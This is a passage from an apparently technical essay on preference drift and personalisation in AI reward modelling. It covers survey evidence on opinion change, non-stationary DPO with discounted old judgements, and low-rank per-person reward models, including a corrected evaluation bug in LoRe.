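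Leaving out the close calls would discard the answers that show most about how a person trades one consideration against another. Repeating a question helps with some of them. The majority of three answers is wrong only 2.8% of the time if Ana errs 10% of the time, but 35% of the time if she is close to indifferent and errs 40% of the time.

Choices between chatbot answers may be noisier than choices between patients. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat 75 comparisons after three days. In each pair, only one answer drew on the person's stored memories. Test-retest agreement, the share of repeated comparisons on which a person gave the same answer both times, was 68%. It was 73.9% where the original preference had been strong and 58.6% where it had been slight. Some of the mismatches were probably not reversals, since participants could answer "about the same" the second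 time.

If every mismatch came from independent noise at a constant rate, 68% agreement would mean that people answer against their preferences 20% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32). A juror model that knew those preferences perfectly would then predict 80% of new answers, while the person's previous answer would predict only 68%. The sample is far too small to treat either figure as typical, but a juror model with 75% accuracy may be much closer to the best possible result than it looks.

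### How people's decisions shifted

Keswani and colleagues divided participants at the median of each stability measure, which gave four groups. They then tracked how many features each person seemed to rely on, using the entropy of the feature weights:

H = −Σ s(k) ln s(k), where s(k) is feature k's share of the total weight.

Entropy is 0 for someone who considers only one feature and ln 8 ≈ 2.08 for someone who weighs all eight equally.

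The 147 participants who were stable on both measures relied on few features and concentrated further on the most important one as the sessions went on. Another 49, who gave stable answers although their fitted models changed, began with more features and then narrowed down in the same way. The choices alone fit two explanations for this narrowing. Participants may have grown tired, in which case their early answers are the better guide to what they value, or making choices may have helped them work out what mattered to them.

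A group of 55 people gave unstable answers, but the models fitted to those answers were relatively stable. These people used many features in every session, and their answers seemed to vary around a fairly constant set of priorities, much as the noise calculation would predict. For them, combining answers from several sessions makes more sense than refitting on the latest session.

The remaining 153 were unstable on both measures. Keswani and colleagues describe large changes in how important different features were to these participants, but also consider that the participants may have answered more haphazardly. This group decided faster than the previous one. The study measures "model shift" by adding up squared changes in the weights from one session to the next. This total can never fall, and it would rise even if a participant's rule stayed fixed, because each session's fit contains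 sampling error. Its strong correlation with session number (0.74) therefore doesn't show that people's priorities moved.

At the end of the study, the researchers asked participants who had completed all five sessions to describe their strategies and rank the features. The most consistent participants had relied on few features but rated more of them as important, so their stated priorities differed from their choices more than other participants' did. Asking jurors for reasons would help explain a changed answer, but developers cannot assume the reasons are accurate. Choice data also cannot show whether the models should follow a particular change.

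### Longer than two weeks

Participants who completed all five sessions did so over an average of 201 hours, a little more than eight days. A change that lasts eight days may be a passing mood or the start of a new conviction. A study this short also cannot show the effects of becoming a parent, of a political upheaval, or of years of using AI systems. The participants were laypeople judging invented patients, and had nothing at stake themselves.

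Public opinion certainly changes over decades. In 1972, more than 40% of US adults supported a law against interracial marriage, and some thirty years later the view was so rare that the General Social Survey dropped the question. But a population can change its mind even if few of its members do, because younger people with different views replace older ones. To separate the two processes, Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, took the survey's three-interview panels and predicted each person's third answer from the first two:

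expected y₃ = α + β[φy₂ + (1 − φ)y₁].

Here β measures how predictable the third answer is, and φ is the share of the prediction that comes from the second answer. If people's answers fluctuate around a fixed baseline, the first two answers predict the third equally well and φ is 0.5. If people's preferences change and stay changed, the second answer predicts the third better than the first does, and φ moves towards 1.

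One question asked whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 gave different answers in the first and second interviews. If their baselines were fixed, their third answer was equally likely to match the first or the second, so about 129 people should have repeated their second answer, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey took the excess of 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, as the evidence of lasting change. That count is probably too low, because some genuine changers would be among the expected 129. If all genuine changers kept their new answer and half of the waverers repeated their second answer, there were about 37 genuine changers, or 1.6% of the sample.

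Of the 183 questions, 75 showed no sign of lasting change. By Kiley and Vaisey's count, most questions had lasting change in under 1% of the sample, and no question had it in more than 5%. These figures are still small if doubled, as in the abortion example.

The exceptions include all six questions on gay rights, which showed lasting individual change at a time when political leaders were publicly changing their positions. Support for legal marijuana also rose in those years, but mainly through generational replacement. Confidence in the executive branch appeared to shift durably in the panel where the presidency changed hands between the first two interviews, because the same words now referred to a different administration. After a model update, a question about trust in "the assistant" would have the same problem, but a comparison of two stored answers would not.

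Age made a consistent difference on 22 questions, and on most of them, lasting change was more common among younger adults. On some, including political ideology and whether people can be trusted, lasting change disappeared after age 30. If preferences about chatbots behave similarly, younger jurors need to be interviewed more often.

By contrast, *Change in personal culture over the life course*, using surveys lasting 3 to 36 years, found strong evidence of lasting individual change. According to Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues' summary in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, 297 of the 428 questions showed such change, but the average change was only about 0.07 standard deviations over ten years. If opinion on a question were evenly split and everyone moved that far in the same direction, support would rise from 50% to about 53%.

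The two sides therefore disagree less than their conclusions imply. A test for any lasting change will detect more of it in longer surveys, even if the changes are tiny. Edelmann and colleagues, who include both Kiley and Vaisey, measured how much individual change contributes to lasting differences between people. They found that change was common but generally small across 609 questions from seven surveys in five countries. A two-year follow-up of PRISM participants is closer to what developers need for preferences about chatbots.

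### Re-interviewing or recruiting

Suppose 40% of users preferred short answers when the developer built a pool of 100 jurors, and 40 of the jurors did too. Four years later, 46% of users prefer short answers. If individuals have changed their minds, some of the jurors probably have too, and new interviews will show that roughly 46 of them now prefer short answers. The developer can refit the models of the jurors who changed and keep the rest.

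The same increase can happen even if no user changes their mind. If a fifth of the users leave, with the same mix of preferences as those who stay, and 70% of their replacements prefer short answers, the new share is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 70% = 46%. Interviewing the original jurors again would still give 40%, so the developer has to recruit some of the newcomers as jurors and retire or reweight jurors who represent users who have left.

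Comparing re-interviewed jurors with a fresh sample of users can separate the two cases if both groups are large. With 100 people in each, the standard error of each share is about five percentage points, nearly as large as the change itself. The two groups must also make errors at similar rates. Errors pull percentages towards an even split, so a true 40% appears as 42% when people err 10% of the time and as 44% when they err 20% of the time. A more careless set of respondents could therefore look like a population that has begun to prefer short answers.

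Replacing the whole pool with a new random sample would cover both kinds of change, but it would cost more and discard the jurors' histories, which the developer needs to tell a change of mind from noise. A chatbot's users can turn over much faster than generations do, as the shift in ChatGPT users' first names within eighteen months suggests. Recruitment is therefore likely to matter sooner for an ensemble that represents a growing user base than for a national opinion survey.

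## Non-stationary DPO: giving old preferences less weight

Sometimes a developer can't interview anybody again and has only a file of comparisons collected over several years. The easiest remedy is to train one model on the whole file but give recent judgements more weight. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) does this with non-stationary direct preference optimisation (NS-DPO), which adds a single number, the discount factor, to ordinary DPO. "Non-stationary" means preferences may change while the developer collects the data.

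Most research on continual learning, in which developers keep training a model as new data arrive, aims to stop the model from forgetting what it learned earlier. But a model trained on preferences should forget some of them. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun et al., 2026), a survey, says that alignment methods have to reweight competing old preferences instead of reusing them all equally. NS-DPO reweights them by age alone.

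### A score that depends on the date

The dynamic Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians had already applied to sports tournaments, lets the score of an answer change with time:

P(a preferred to a′ at time t) = σ(r(x, a, t) − r(x, a′, t))

Here x is the prompt, and a and a′ are the two answers. Suppose Ana's score for short answers is 2 higher than her score for long ones in January, but 1 lower in December. Her probability of picking the short answer falls from 0.88 to 0.27. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model has to fit one score gap to both months, so her change of mind looks like noise.

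Estimating a separate score for every date would take a great deal of data. Son and colleagues estimate only the current score, at time T, and let older comparisons contribute less to it. They minimise

L = −Σ γ^(T − t − 1) log σ(r(x, a, T) − r(x, a′, T)),

where a is the answer that the annotator picked at time t, and γ lies between 0 and 1. The newest judgements date from T − 1 and have a weight of 1. As γ approaches 1, the formula becomes the ordinary one.

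NS-DPO replaces the score with DPO's implicit reward, which measures how much more probable the tuned model makes an answer than the original model did. Each comparison pushes the tuned model towards the chosen answer, with a strength scaled by γ^(T − t − 1). Training takes no more compute than ordinary DPO.

With γ = 0.95, a judgement loses half its weight about every 13.5 steps. After 50 steps the weight is 0.077, and after 99 steps it is 0.006. The weights of a long history add up to

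1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20,

the total weight of 20 fresh steps. The precision is better than this suggests, because many lightly weighted judgements still average out some noise. Kish's formula gives an effective sample of (1 + γ) / (1 − γ) = 39 steps. A value of γ means little without the length of a step: 13.5 steps is about three months if each step is a week, and over a year if each is a month.

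### Old evidence or too little evidence

Suppose the share of users who prefer short answers rises steadily from 40% to 60% over 100 steps, and a developer collects 20 judgements at each step. She estimates the current share with a weighted average. With a lower γ, her estimate relies on more recent judgements, but effectively on fewer of them. In the table, the errors are in percentage points, and the last column is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors.

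| γ | Average age of evidence, in steps | Error from old evidence | Random error | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.5 | 9.9 | 1.1 | 10.0 |
| 0.95 | 18.4 | 3.7 | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| 0.9 | 9.0 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| 0.8 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Of these four values, 0.9 is the best. If opinion moved twice as fast, 0.8 would do better, and if it didn't move at all, 1 would be best.

A sliding window gives every judgement a weight of 1 up to a cut-off age and 0 after that. (A later section describes windows that drop whole jurors.) For a steady trend and a long history, windowing and discounting are equivalent in this simple average. A 39-step window has the same effective sample size as γ = 0.95 and the same average age, 19 steps. The two methods differ after a sudden change. Twenty steps after a break, outdated judgements make up 49% of the window's weight and 36% of the discounted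 weight. By 39 steps, they have all left the window but still make up 14% of the discounted weight.

Restarting means discarding everything from before a break. If one event changed people's minds and the developer knows its date, this removes all the outdated evidence at once. But three steps after restarting she has only 60 judgements, so her random error is about 6.5 points. Restarting also depends on detecting the break through monitoring. A false alarm makes her discard good data, and a gradual change has no date at which to restart. Son and colleagues cite earlier work on restarting but did not test the method.

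### What the guarantee covers

Son and colleagues also prove a limit on how badly NS-DPO can do. Let θ(t) be the list of d numbers that defines the best model for the preferences at time t. They assume that the total distance it travels is bounded:

Σ ‖θ(t + 1) − θ(t)‖ ≤ B.

The budget B allows one large jump or many small steps. The regret R is the average reward that the trained model loses, by current preferences, compared with the best model. If the developer sets γ = 1 − √(B / (dT)), then with high probability

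R = Õ(d · B^(1/2) · n^(−1/4)),

where n is the number of comparisons and Õ leaves out constants and logarithms. Four times as much drift doubles the bound, and it takes sixteen times as many comparisons to halve it. With fixed preferences, standard methods have bounds that shrink as n^(−1/2), so four times as many comparisons are enough.

The proof separates learning error, which comes from finite and noisy data, from tracking error, which comes from judgements made under older preferences. Raising γ increases the bound on tracking error in proportion to (1 − γ)^(−3/2). Lowering γ increases another factor, because fewer comparisons carry much weight. The rule for γ balances these two effects, much as in the table.

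The theorem treats B as known, but a developer rarely knows how far opinion has moved. It also covers only log-linear models, which score answers by a weighted sum of fixed features, and it requires some comparisons from every time step. The theorem assumes that n grows in proportion to T, the length of the history. If opinion drifts at a constant rate, B also grows in proportion to T, and the bound grows as T^(1/4), so it is of little use to a developer whose users turn over steadily. More data tightens the bound only if total drift grows more slowly than √T. No method can remove the error when opinion keeps moving and each step brings only a few judgements.

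### Experiments with constructed drift

Son and colleagues simulated the preference drift in all their experiments rather than observing people change their minds, so they knew exactly what had changed and when.

The simplest test used an artificial decision-maker with eight preference weights and 20 comparisons at each of 100 time steps. The weights stayed fixed for the first third, rotated to new values during the second, and then stayed fixed again. Ordinary DPO did worst. NS-DPO and a sliding-window version ended up about equally accurate, but NS-DPO needed fewer training steps. NS-DPO kept its accuracy above 80% for every γ from 0.5 to 0.97, whereas the window worked best at 33 time steps, almost exactly the length of the final stable period. That stable period makes a low γ look safer than it would be if preferences kept changing, but it also favours a window of the right length. The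 theorem's rule would give a γ of about 0.94 here, because the true weights move a distance of about 3.14.

In the other experiments, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat, a language model released in 2023. The baselines were DPO and a related method called IPO, which both ignore dates, and "tDPO", which writes the time step into the prompt. The researchers measured reward accuracy, the share of new pairs on which the tuned model's implicit reward was higher for the currently preferred answer.

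To simulate a sudden change, they labelled 10,000 comparisons from the UltraFeedback dataset with one reward model (PairRM) before a chosen step and another (ArmoRM) afterwards. They also varied the share of pairs on which the two reward models disagreed, from 50% to 100%. When the switch came at step 81, only 20% of the comparisons carried current labels, but a γ of 0.95 gave them about 65% of the weight. When it came at step 51, 50% of the comparisons carried current labels and received 93% of the weight. NS-DPO's accuracy stayed above chance (50%) in every condition. DPO fell further behind NS-DPO as the switch came later and reversed more labels.

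A second test switched from ArmoRM's helpfulness score to its safety score, which often conflict on requests such as how best to rob a store. Across the sudden-change experiments, NS-DPO led the baselines by up to 20 percentage points. In the second test, however, the researchers set γ with a formula that uses the date of the switch. For a switch at step 80, the formula gives 0.77, which gives a judgement from just before the switch a weight of about 0.005. A developer who knew the date could have restarted training with only the judgements made after it, and a comparison with that approach would have been informative.

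NS-DPO's lead also depended on how many preferences changed. On UltraFeedback, NS-DPO and DPO performed about equally when the reward models disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer. Even the mildest sudden change in the study, 50%, is far larger than the shifts in the surveys described earlier, where most questions showed lasting change in a few per cent of people at most. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether discounting would help with the amount of drift a developer might see in a year or two.

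To test gradual change, Son and colleagues used survey data on opinions in different countries. The labels followed US opinion for the first 33 steps, then shifted towards opinion in Germany, Japan or Brazil, and followed the second country for the last 33. They kept only answers whose popularity differed by at least 20 percentage points between the two countries. NS-DPO scored above 60%, compared with around 55% for the methods that ignored dates, and writing the time step into the prompt made little difference. In a gradual version of the switch from helpfulness to safety, NS-DPO led DPO by more than 10 points, though the size of the lead depended on γ. The printed formula for that experiment has its mixing weights reversed, probably because of a misprint, since taken literally it would produce two sudden jumps.

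When preferences didn't drift, NS-DPO matched DPO on UltraFeedback. Son and colleagues conclude that discounting does no harm when a developer doesn't know whether preferences have changed. That conclusion seems too general. By Kish's formula, γ = 0.95 reduced the 10,000 comparisons to the equivalent of about 3,850, which was evidently still plenty for this task. A juror with twenty ratings has none to spare. The test also used only 500 comparisons, so it could have missed a difference of two or three points.

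### Discounting inside a jury

The same weights can be used to fit a juror model. Training without dates pulled Ana's juror model towards 1.5, midway between her ten ratings of 0 from 2021 and her ten ratings of 3 from 2024. With monthly steps and γ = 0.95, each 2021 rating has a weight of 0.16, and the best fit is about 2.6. This weighting requires the date of each judgement. The date a dataset was released or bought is a poor substitute if annotators worked on it for years.

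NS-DPO applies the same discount rate to every person and topic. If Ana had really changed her mind, even 2.6 would be too low. If Ben merely fluctuates around a fixed view, as the survey panels suggest most people do on most questions, his old answers are as good as his new ones and discounting them only adds noise. Estimating a separate rate for each juror is hardly feasible, because even 20 repeated questions aren't enough to distinguish a small real change from chance. A rate for each topic is more realistic, because the developer can pool all jurors' repeated answers.

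In a pooled model, discounting can also remove almost all the influence of people who were sampled early. Suppose all the judgements in the first 20 of 100 steps come from group B, and all the later ones come from group A. Group B supplied 20% of the judgements, but with γ = 0.95 it gets about 1% of the weight, though nobody in it changed their mind. The country experiment has the same structure. A developer who hired American annotators first and German ones later would get similar data, and NS-DPO would fit the Germans' preferences even if half the users were still American. Son and colleagues count a change in who gets asked as one cause of drift, which makes sense only if the users have changed in the same way.

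Separate juror models avoid most of this problem. If all of a juror's answers are equally old, discounting multiplies their weights by the same number. Her model's best fit stays the same, apart from the effect of any regularisation, and the model keeps its vote. Where juror models share layers, as in Jury Learning, the developer would also have to rescale the answers' weights so that every juror has the same total. Otherwise the shared layers would mostly reflect recent recruits. Rescaling preserves group B's influence, but the developer would need new interviews to find out whether the group's old answers still hold.

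Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, consider preferences that differ across regions and demographic groups as well as over time. Distributionally robust training generally prepares a model for the worst case among populations that resemble the training data. It doesn't need dated preference data, but it protects against a range of possible changes rather than tracking the one that happened.

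### When fresher preferences barely change the model

All of this assumes that preference data strongly affect the final model, which *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to doubt. The study followed Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and then through preference optimisation. At intervals, the models answered 550 questions drawn from PRISM prompts, covering 11 topics, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

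Supervised fine-tuning had large, early effects that depended on the training examples. Training on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised the smaller Llama model's average probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, instead raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15 points.

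The researchers then trained the models on UltraFeedback and another common preference dataset, HH-RLHF. They report "minimal to no" change in values, but "smaller and less consistent" change would be a fairer description, at least for SimPO, a variant of DPO. On UltraFeedback, SimPO raised support on climate change by 27 points, more than Alpaca had shifted answers about immigration. DPO changed the probabilities for abortion, immigration and climate change by at most 13 points.

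However, Bhatia and colleagues offer a convincing explanation. In both datasets, the chosen and rejected answers usually took similar positions and differed in length, tone or style. To test this explanation, they generated pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. DPO raised support on immigration by 53 points when the supportive answer was chosen, but moved the model only part of the way towards opposition when the opposing answer was chosen. PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm often used in RLHF, hardly moved the model in either case, probably because of its KL penalty. A weaker penalty allowed larger changes.

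If both answers in every recent comparison take the same position on immigration, discounting older comparisons may update the model's style but will teach it little about current opinion on the issue. Developers who want to follow changes in values therefore need recent comparisons between answers that express different values.

They may also need to update the examples used for supervised fine-tuning. Son and colleagues first trained their starting model on the preferred answers in each dataset and apparently discounted the old ones only afterwards. They measured how accurately the tuned model ranked existing answers, whereas Bhatia and colleagues examined what the models wrote. A model tuned with NS-DPO could rank the newly preferred answer first and still seldom produce it. A jury that chooses among a chatbot's drafts doesn't require retraining the chatbot, but it can follow a change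 in values only if at least one draft reflects it.

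## Low-rank reward models: adding a person from a few answers

Discounting makes better use of judgements a developer already has, but it can't add new people. Jury Learning could add a person only by retraining the whole model. Low-rank reward models make adding a person much easier, because they describe each person with a few numbers and keep the rest of the model fixed.

It is less clear that a few answers reveal much about an individual. A formatting bug affected the best-known results, and a corrected test on two datasets from real people showed no reliable benefit from fitting models to individuals.

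### A person as a weight vector

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, start from a frozen language model that turns a prompt x and an answer y into an embedding e(x, y), a list of 4,096 numbers. A matrix V, which holds the reward basis, turns the embedding into K scores. A person's weight vector w states how much each score matters to her:

r(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V w

Training finds the K scores that best explain the annotators' choices. One score might reflect brevity and another plain wording. The model is called "low-rank" because it assumes that a few scores are enough to reconstruct everyone's rewards for every answer. With K = 8, the basis takes 32,768 numbers and each extra person adds eight, whereas a separate linear reward model on the same embedding would take 4,096 numbers per person.

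Let Δ be the embedding of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. Joint training finds V and all the weight vectors together by minimising

Σ(u) (1/n(u)) Σ log(1 + exp(−Δᵀ V w(u))),

where n(u) is the number of comparisons from annotator u. This is the Bradley-Terry model again, and dividing by n(u) gives every annotator the same influence on the basis, however many comparisons they judged. When a newcomer arrives, the developer freezes V and fits only the newcomer's w. The existing juror models don't change at all.

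Two other groups proposed the same architecture in the same year. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) introduces PReF and concentrates on which questions to ask. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) introduces the reward-feature model (RFM) and analyses how much data the shared part needs. LoRe requires the weights to be non-negative and sum to 1, while PReF and RFM allow negative weights.

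Fitting a new person is ordinary logistic regression, which standard software solves reliably. Joint training is harder because V and the weights multiply each other, so training can settle on a poor solution. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore start training from a rough matrix factorisation of the recorded choices and penalise large weights. When they left out either step, results varied much more between training runs.

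### Fitting a newcomer by hand

Suppose that the basis has two functions, brevity and plain wording, and that a new user called Dina judges three pairs. The scores of the answer she chose, minus those of the answer she rejected, are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1). In the last pair, she chose the shorter answer although its wording was less plain. Her weight vector minimises

L(w) = Σ log(1 + exp(−w·d)) + ½‖w‖²,

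where d is the score difference for each pair. Without the penalty ½‖w‖², her weights would grow forever, since some weights fit all three answers and larger ones always fit them better.

Newton's method starts at w = 0, where every predicted probability is 0.5. The gradient there is −0.5 times the sum of the differences:

g = −0.5 × (2, 0) = (−1, 0).

The curvature matrix is

H = 0.25 Σ d dᵀ + I, with rows (1.5, −0.25) and (−0.25, 1.5).

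The first step solves H w = −g, which gives

w = (1.5, 0.25) / 2.1875 ≈ (0.69, 0.11).

A second step changes neither number at two decimal places. The fitted model assigns probabilities of 67%, 53% and 64% to Dina's three choices. If a new answer is two points plainer than its rival but one point longer, the model predicts a 39% chance that she picks it, because brevity has about six times the weight of plain wording.

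That conclusion depends almost entirely on her last answer. If she had answered the other way, the weights would be (0.11, 0.69), and the model would describe someone who cares mostly about plain wording. If newcomers waver as much as the participants in the kidney study, an error like this would be common after only three answers.

LoRe constrains the weights to be non-negative and add up to 1, which makes the fit even more extreme. With no penalty, the best fit to Dina's answers is (1, 0), which ignores wording. The constraint also prevents LoRe from representing someone who dislikes what a basis function rewards, unless the basis also contains the reverse function.

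### Choosing the questions

PReF chooses each question in the light of the newcomer's earlier answers. It looks for the pair whose predicted outcome could vary most, given what remains uncertain about her weights. For a score difference d, this uncertainty is proportional to

√(dᵀ H⁻¹ d),

where H is the same curvature matrix, recalculated after every answer. With the H above, a pair in which one answer is both shorter and plainer has an uncertainty of 0.89. A pair that sets brevity against plain wording has 0.76, for a difference of the same size. PReF would therefore show Dina the shorter, plainer answer next to a longer, more complicated one. The question looks too easy, but her earlier answers say more about the balance between the two qualities than about how much she cares about them overall. PReF generates two answers with roughly the required scores instead of searching a stock of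 existing pairs.

In Shenfeld and colleagues' tests, 15 chosen questions were as informative as more than 40 random ones. The users in these tests were simulated. In one dataset, language models played 84 users, each with two traits, such as a taste for concise answers. After five answers from a simulated newcomer, a language-model judge preferred the personalised output to the standard output 77% of the time. This rose to 83% after ten answers, but only to 85% after twenty. The method needs many people to judge the same pair, which PRISM's participants did not do, so when Shenfeld and colleagues used PRISM, they had language models supply the missing judgements.

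In the one experiment with people, 28 volunteers each answered 15 questions, then made 15 comparisons between GPT-4o's normal answer and a version rewritten to suit their fitted preferences. They chose the rewritten version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This is encouraging, especially as the basis came entirely from simulated users. But the volunteers never saw answers tailored to somebody else. A rewrite towards what most people like would also win more than half the time, so the 67% doesn't show how much the personal weights contributed.

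### More people or more answers from each

A newcomer's weights are only as good as the basis they refer to. If a developer can afford 2,000 comparisons to train one, she has to decide how many people should supply them. Barreto and colleagues derive a limit on the gap between a model's average error on its training data and its average error across the population. For m raters who give n answers each, the gap is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no larger than

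(1/3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(A/n + B))], where g = ln(2/δ).

The error is on a scale from 0 to 1. A measures how much the error varies between questions for the same person, and B measures how much the average error varies between people. Extra answers from each rater shrink A/n but don't change B, so with a fixed set of raters the limit never reaches zero. The values below use A = 0.08, B = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, chosen for illustration.

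| Raters | Answers from each | Total answers | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 0.169 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 0.056 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 200 | 20,000 | 0.053 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 20,000 | 0.015 |

Collecting ten times as many answers from the same 100 people hardly improves the guarantee, whereas having ten times as many people reduces the gap by almost three quarters. For a fixed total number of answers, the best plan under the formula is to get one answer each from as many people as possible.

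One answer per person is enough to help train a basis, but not to build a juror or to check whether somebody is consistent. It would make sense to learn the basis from many people who each answer a few questions, and to recruit jurors separately to answer a few dozen each. The formula also assumes that the raters are a random sample of a population that stays the same, so the guarantee doesn't cover preference drift or gaps in recruitment.

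Barreto and colleagues simulated all of the users in their experiments. They wrote 13 simple measures of an answer, such as its length or number of adverbs, and each user liked or disliked each measure. RFM had to learn its own features from the users' choices. With ten answers from each of 500 new users, it correctly predicted about 70% of their other choices. Thirty answers were enough for it to adapt well, and fifty improved the best versions only slightly.

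An existing reward model may be hard to adapt to new people if it was trained without rater identities. Barreto and colleagues refitted the last layer of one such model to each newcomer's ten answers, and it did no better than before. Its features had apparently lost the distinctions on which people disagreed. A developer therefore needs to record who gave each answer before she trains the basis, as well as when she adds jurors.

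Another test used existing reward models as stand-ins for newcomers, with 50 answers from each. RFM matched or beat the ordinary model in most cases. However, the researchers had removed every example on which two or fewer stand-ins disagreed with the majority, and personalisation can help least on those examples.

### Results for real people

LoRe had the largest published tests on real newcomers. On PRISM, it reportedly predicted 71% of the choices of 643 people from about four answers each, compared with 61% for a single pooled model. But Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found a serious error in the released code. It stored each chosen answer as plain text and each rejected answer as a Python list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the chosen answer from its punctuation.

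When Eldagla and colleagues ran the code with this error, accuracy was about 98%. After they corrected it, accuracy fell to about 59%, no better than the reward model LoRe started from. They report, citing private correspondence with LoRe's developers, that the error affected the published figures. Subtracting this drop from the published figures would not correct them, because it was measured in the rerun. The rival methods in LoRe's tables used the same embeddings, so the ranking of the methods is also uncertain.

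Eldagla and colleagues then asked how much of a fitted model is personal. Their method, Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD), splits each weight vector into a part that everyone shares and a personal deviation:

w(u) = w̄ + δ(u).

Setting every δ(u) to zero leaves one reward model for everybody, so the loss of accuracy measures what the personal parts contributed. The researchers ran this test on 200 English-speaking users in Community Alignment, a preference dataset from five countries. Half of them had supplied more than 225 comparisons. RBD was about three percentage points more accurate than the reward model it started from, but removing all the personal parts changed its accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. Even the 37 users with at least 250 comparisons gained nothing from personalisation, and the results on PRISM were similar.

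Results were no better for 60 people who were not in the training data. The shared preferences alone predicted 66.6% of their choices. Accuracy was 65.4% after fitting a personal deviation to five answers and 66.1% after fitting it to fifty. These differences are small and uncertain, but personal fitting did not improve accuracy in either case.

The table compares the results for newcomers. An asterisk marks LoRe's published figures, which predate the correction.

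| Study and dataset | Newcomers | Answers from each | Accuracy after fitting | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues, PersonalLLM | 1,000 simulated | 9 | 93.3%* | Pooled model: 86.4%* |
| Bose and colleagues, Reddit summaries | 20 real | 50 | 66.7%* | Pooled model: 64.3%* |
| Bose and colleagues, PRISM | 643 real | About 4 | 71.0%* | Pooled model: 61.0%* |
| Barreto and colleagues, UltraFeedback | 500 simulated | 10 | About 70% | GPT-4o, shown the same answers: about 50% |
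| Eldagla and colleagues, Community Alignment | 60 real | 10 | 65.5% | Shared preferences only: 66.6% |

To test whether RBD can detect individual differences, Eldagla and colleagues ran it on data with differences built in. For 60 simulated users with sharply conflicting tastes, a single shared model was right 52% of the time, and the fitted personal models were right 91% of the time. They also added an artificial preference to PRISM's real embeddings, splitting users into two opposing camps. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83% with about 15 comparisons per person. RBD can therefore find strong differences in datasets of this size, though it may miss weaker ones, or ones that the embedding represents in a more complicated way. Freedman, who advocates juries of individual models, is a co-author of the study, so the result is harder to dismiss as a sceptic's.

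In Jury Learning, by contrast, identifying the individual annotator brought most of the improvement. The type of data may explain part of the difference. Gordon and colleagues predicted ratings of single comments, where it helps to know that someone is generally lenient. When a person compares two answers, general leniency raises both scores equally and cancels out.

Some tasks also leave little room for personalisation. Dong and colleagues define this room as the gap between a pooled model's accuracy and individuals' consistency with themselves. In their data on Reddit summaries, the majority label matched each of five real annotators 81% to 87% of the time. They suspect that people are at most 90% consistent with themselves, although they did not measure this. If so, even a perfect personal model could improve on a perfect majority model by only three to nine percentage points. Most methods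 they tried performed about equally well on this dataset. Personalisation helped far more on a simulated dataset with deliberately opposed preferences. Good results with simulated users may therefore reflect how much disagreement the researchers put in.

Dong and colleagues also tried giving a simulated newcomer the reward model of the most similar existing user. This was only slightly better than using the pooled model, so copying the nearest neighbour is probably a poor way to model a new member of the ensemble. The losses in safety and reasoning they found came from fine-tuning a whole reward model for each user. They did not test LoRe, PReF or RFM, which leave most of the model unchanged when a person is added.

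In Eldagla and colleagues' results, the models fitted to individuals all stayed close to the shared preferences. A jury of such weakly personalized models would almost always vote the same way, and an operator could mistake this for agreement among the people they represent.

### Reweighting an existing ensemble

A developer who never recorded annotators' identities has another option. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, train one network with 100 output "heads", each of which is a complete reward model. All the heads learn from the same pooled comparisons, and a fixed random network added to each head keeps them from becoming identical. The method, HyRe, then gives head k the weight

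w(k) = exp(−E(k)) / Σ exp(−E(j)),

where E(k) is the number of the newcomer's answers that the head predicts wrongly. Suppose that three heads make one, two and four errors on Dina's first five answers. Their weights are 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. Each error multiplies a head's weight by 0.37 before rescaling, so one careless answer can't eliminate a head that is otherwise right. When Lee and colleagues used a loss that also punished confident mistakes more heavily, accuracy on one safety dataset after ten examples was 62% instead of 71%.

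HyRe needs no further training and adds less than 1% to the computation needed to run the model. It treats disagreements between copies of a reward model as possible differences in taste, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues treated them as a sign of error. HyRe's randomly varied heads may not differ in the ways that people do.

Lee and colleagues mostly tested how well HyRe adapts to a dataset, such as one about refusing harmful requests, rather than to a person. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, their smaller starting model scored 88.4%. HyRe lowered this to 86.5% with one example per dataset, but raised it to 88.5% with five and 89.7% with ten. The best possible weighting of the heads would have scored 93.1%.

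Reweighting is also limited to combinations of the ensemble's existing heads, so if none matches what a newcomer wants, more answers from her won't produce one. On a harmlessness dataset, HyRe raised accuracy from the starting model's 52% to 58%, while fine-tuning on the same kind of data reached 73%. On four datasets from WILDS, a collection that tests models on data unlike their training data, HyRe did no better than weighting the heads equally.

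### What a frozen basis leaves out

Low-rank models have the same limitation. They can accommodate a juror who starts to care more about brevity and less about wording with just a new weight vector, but no weight vector can represent a juror who starts to care about something outside the basis.

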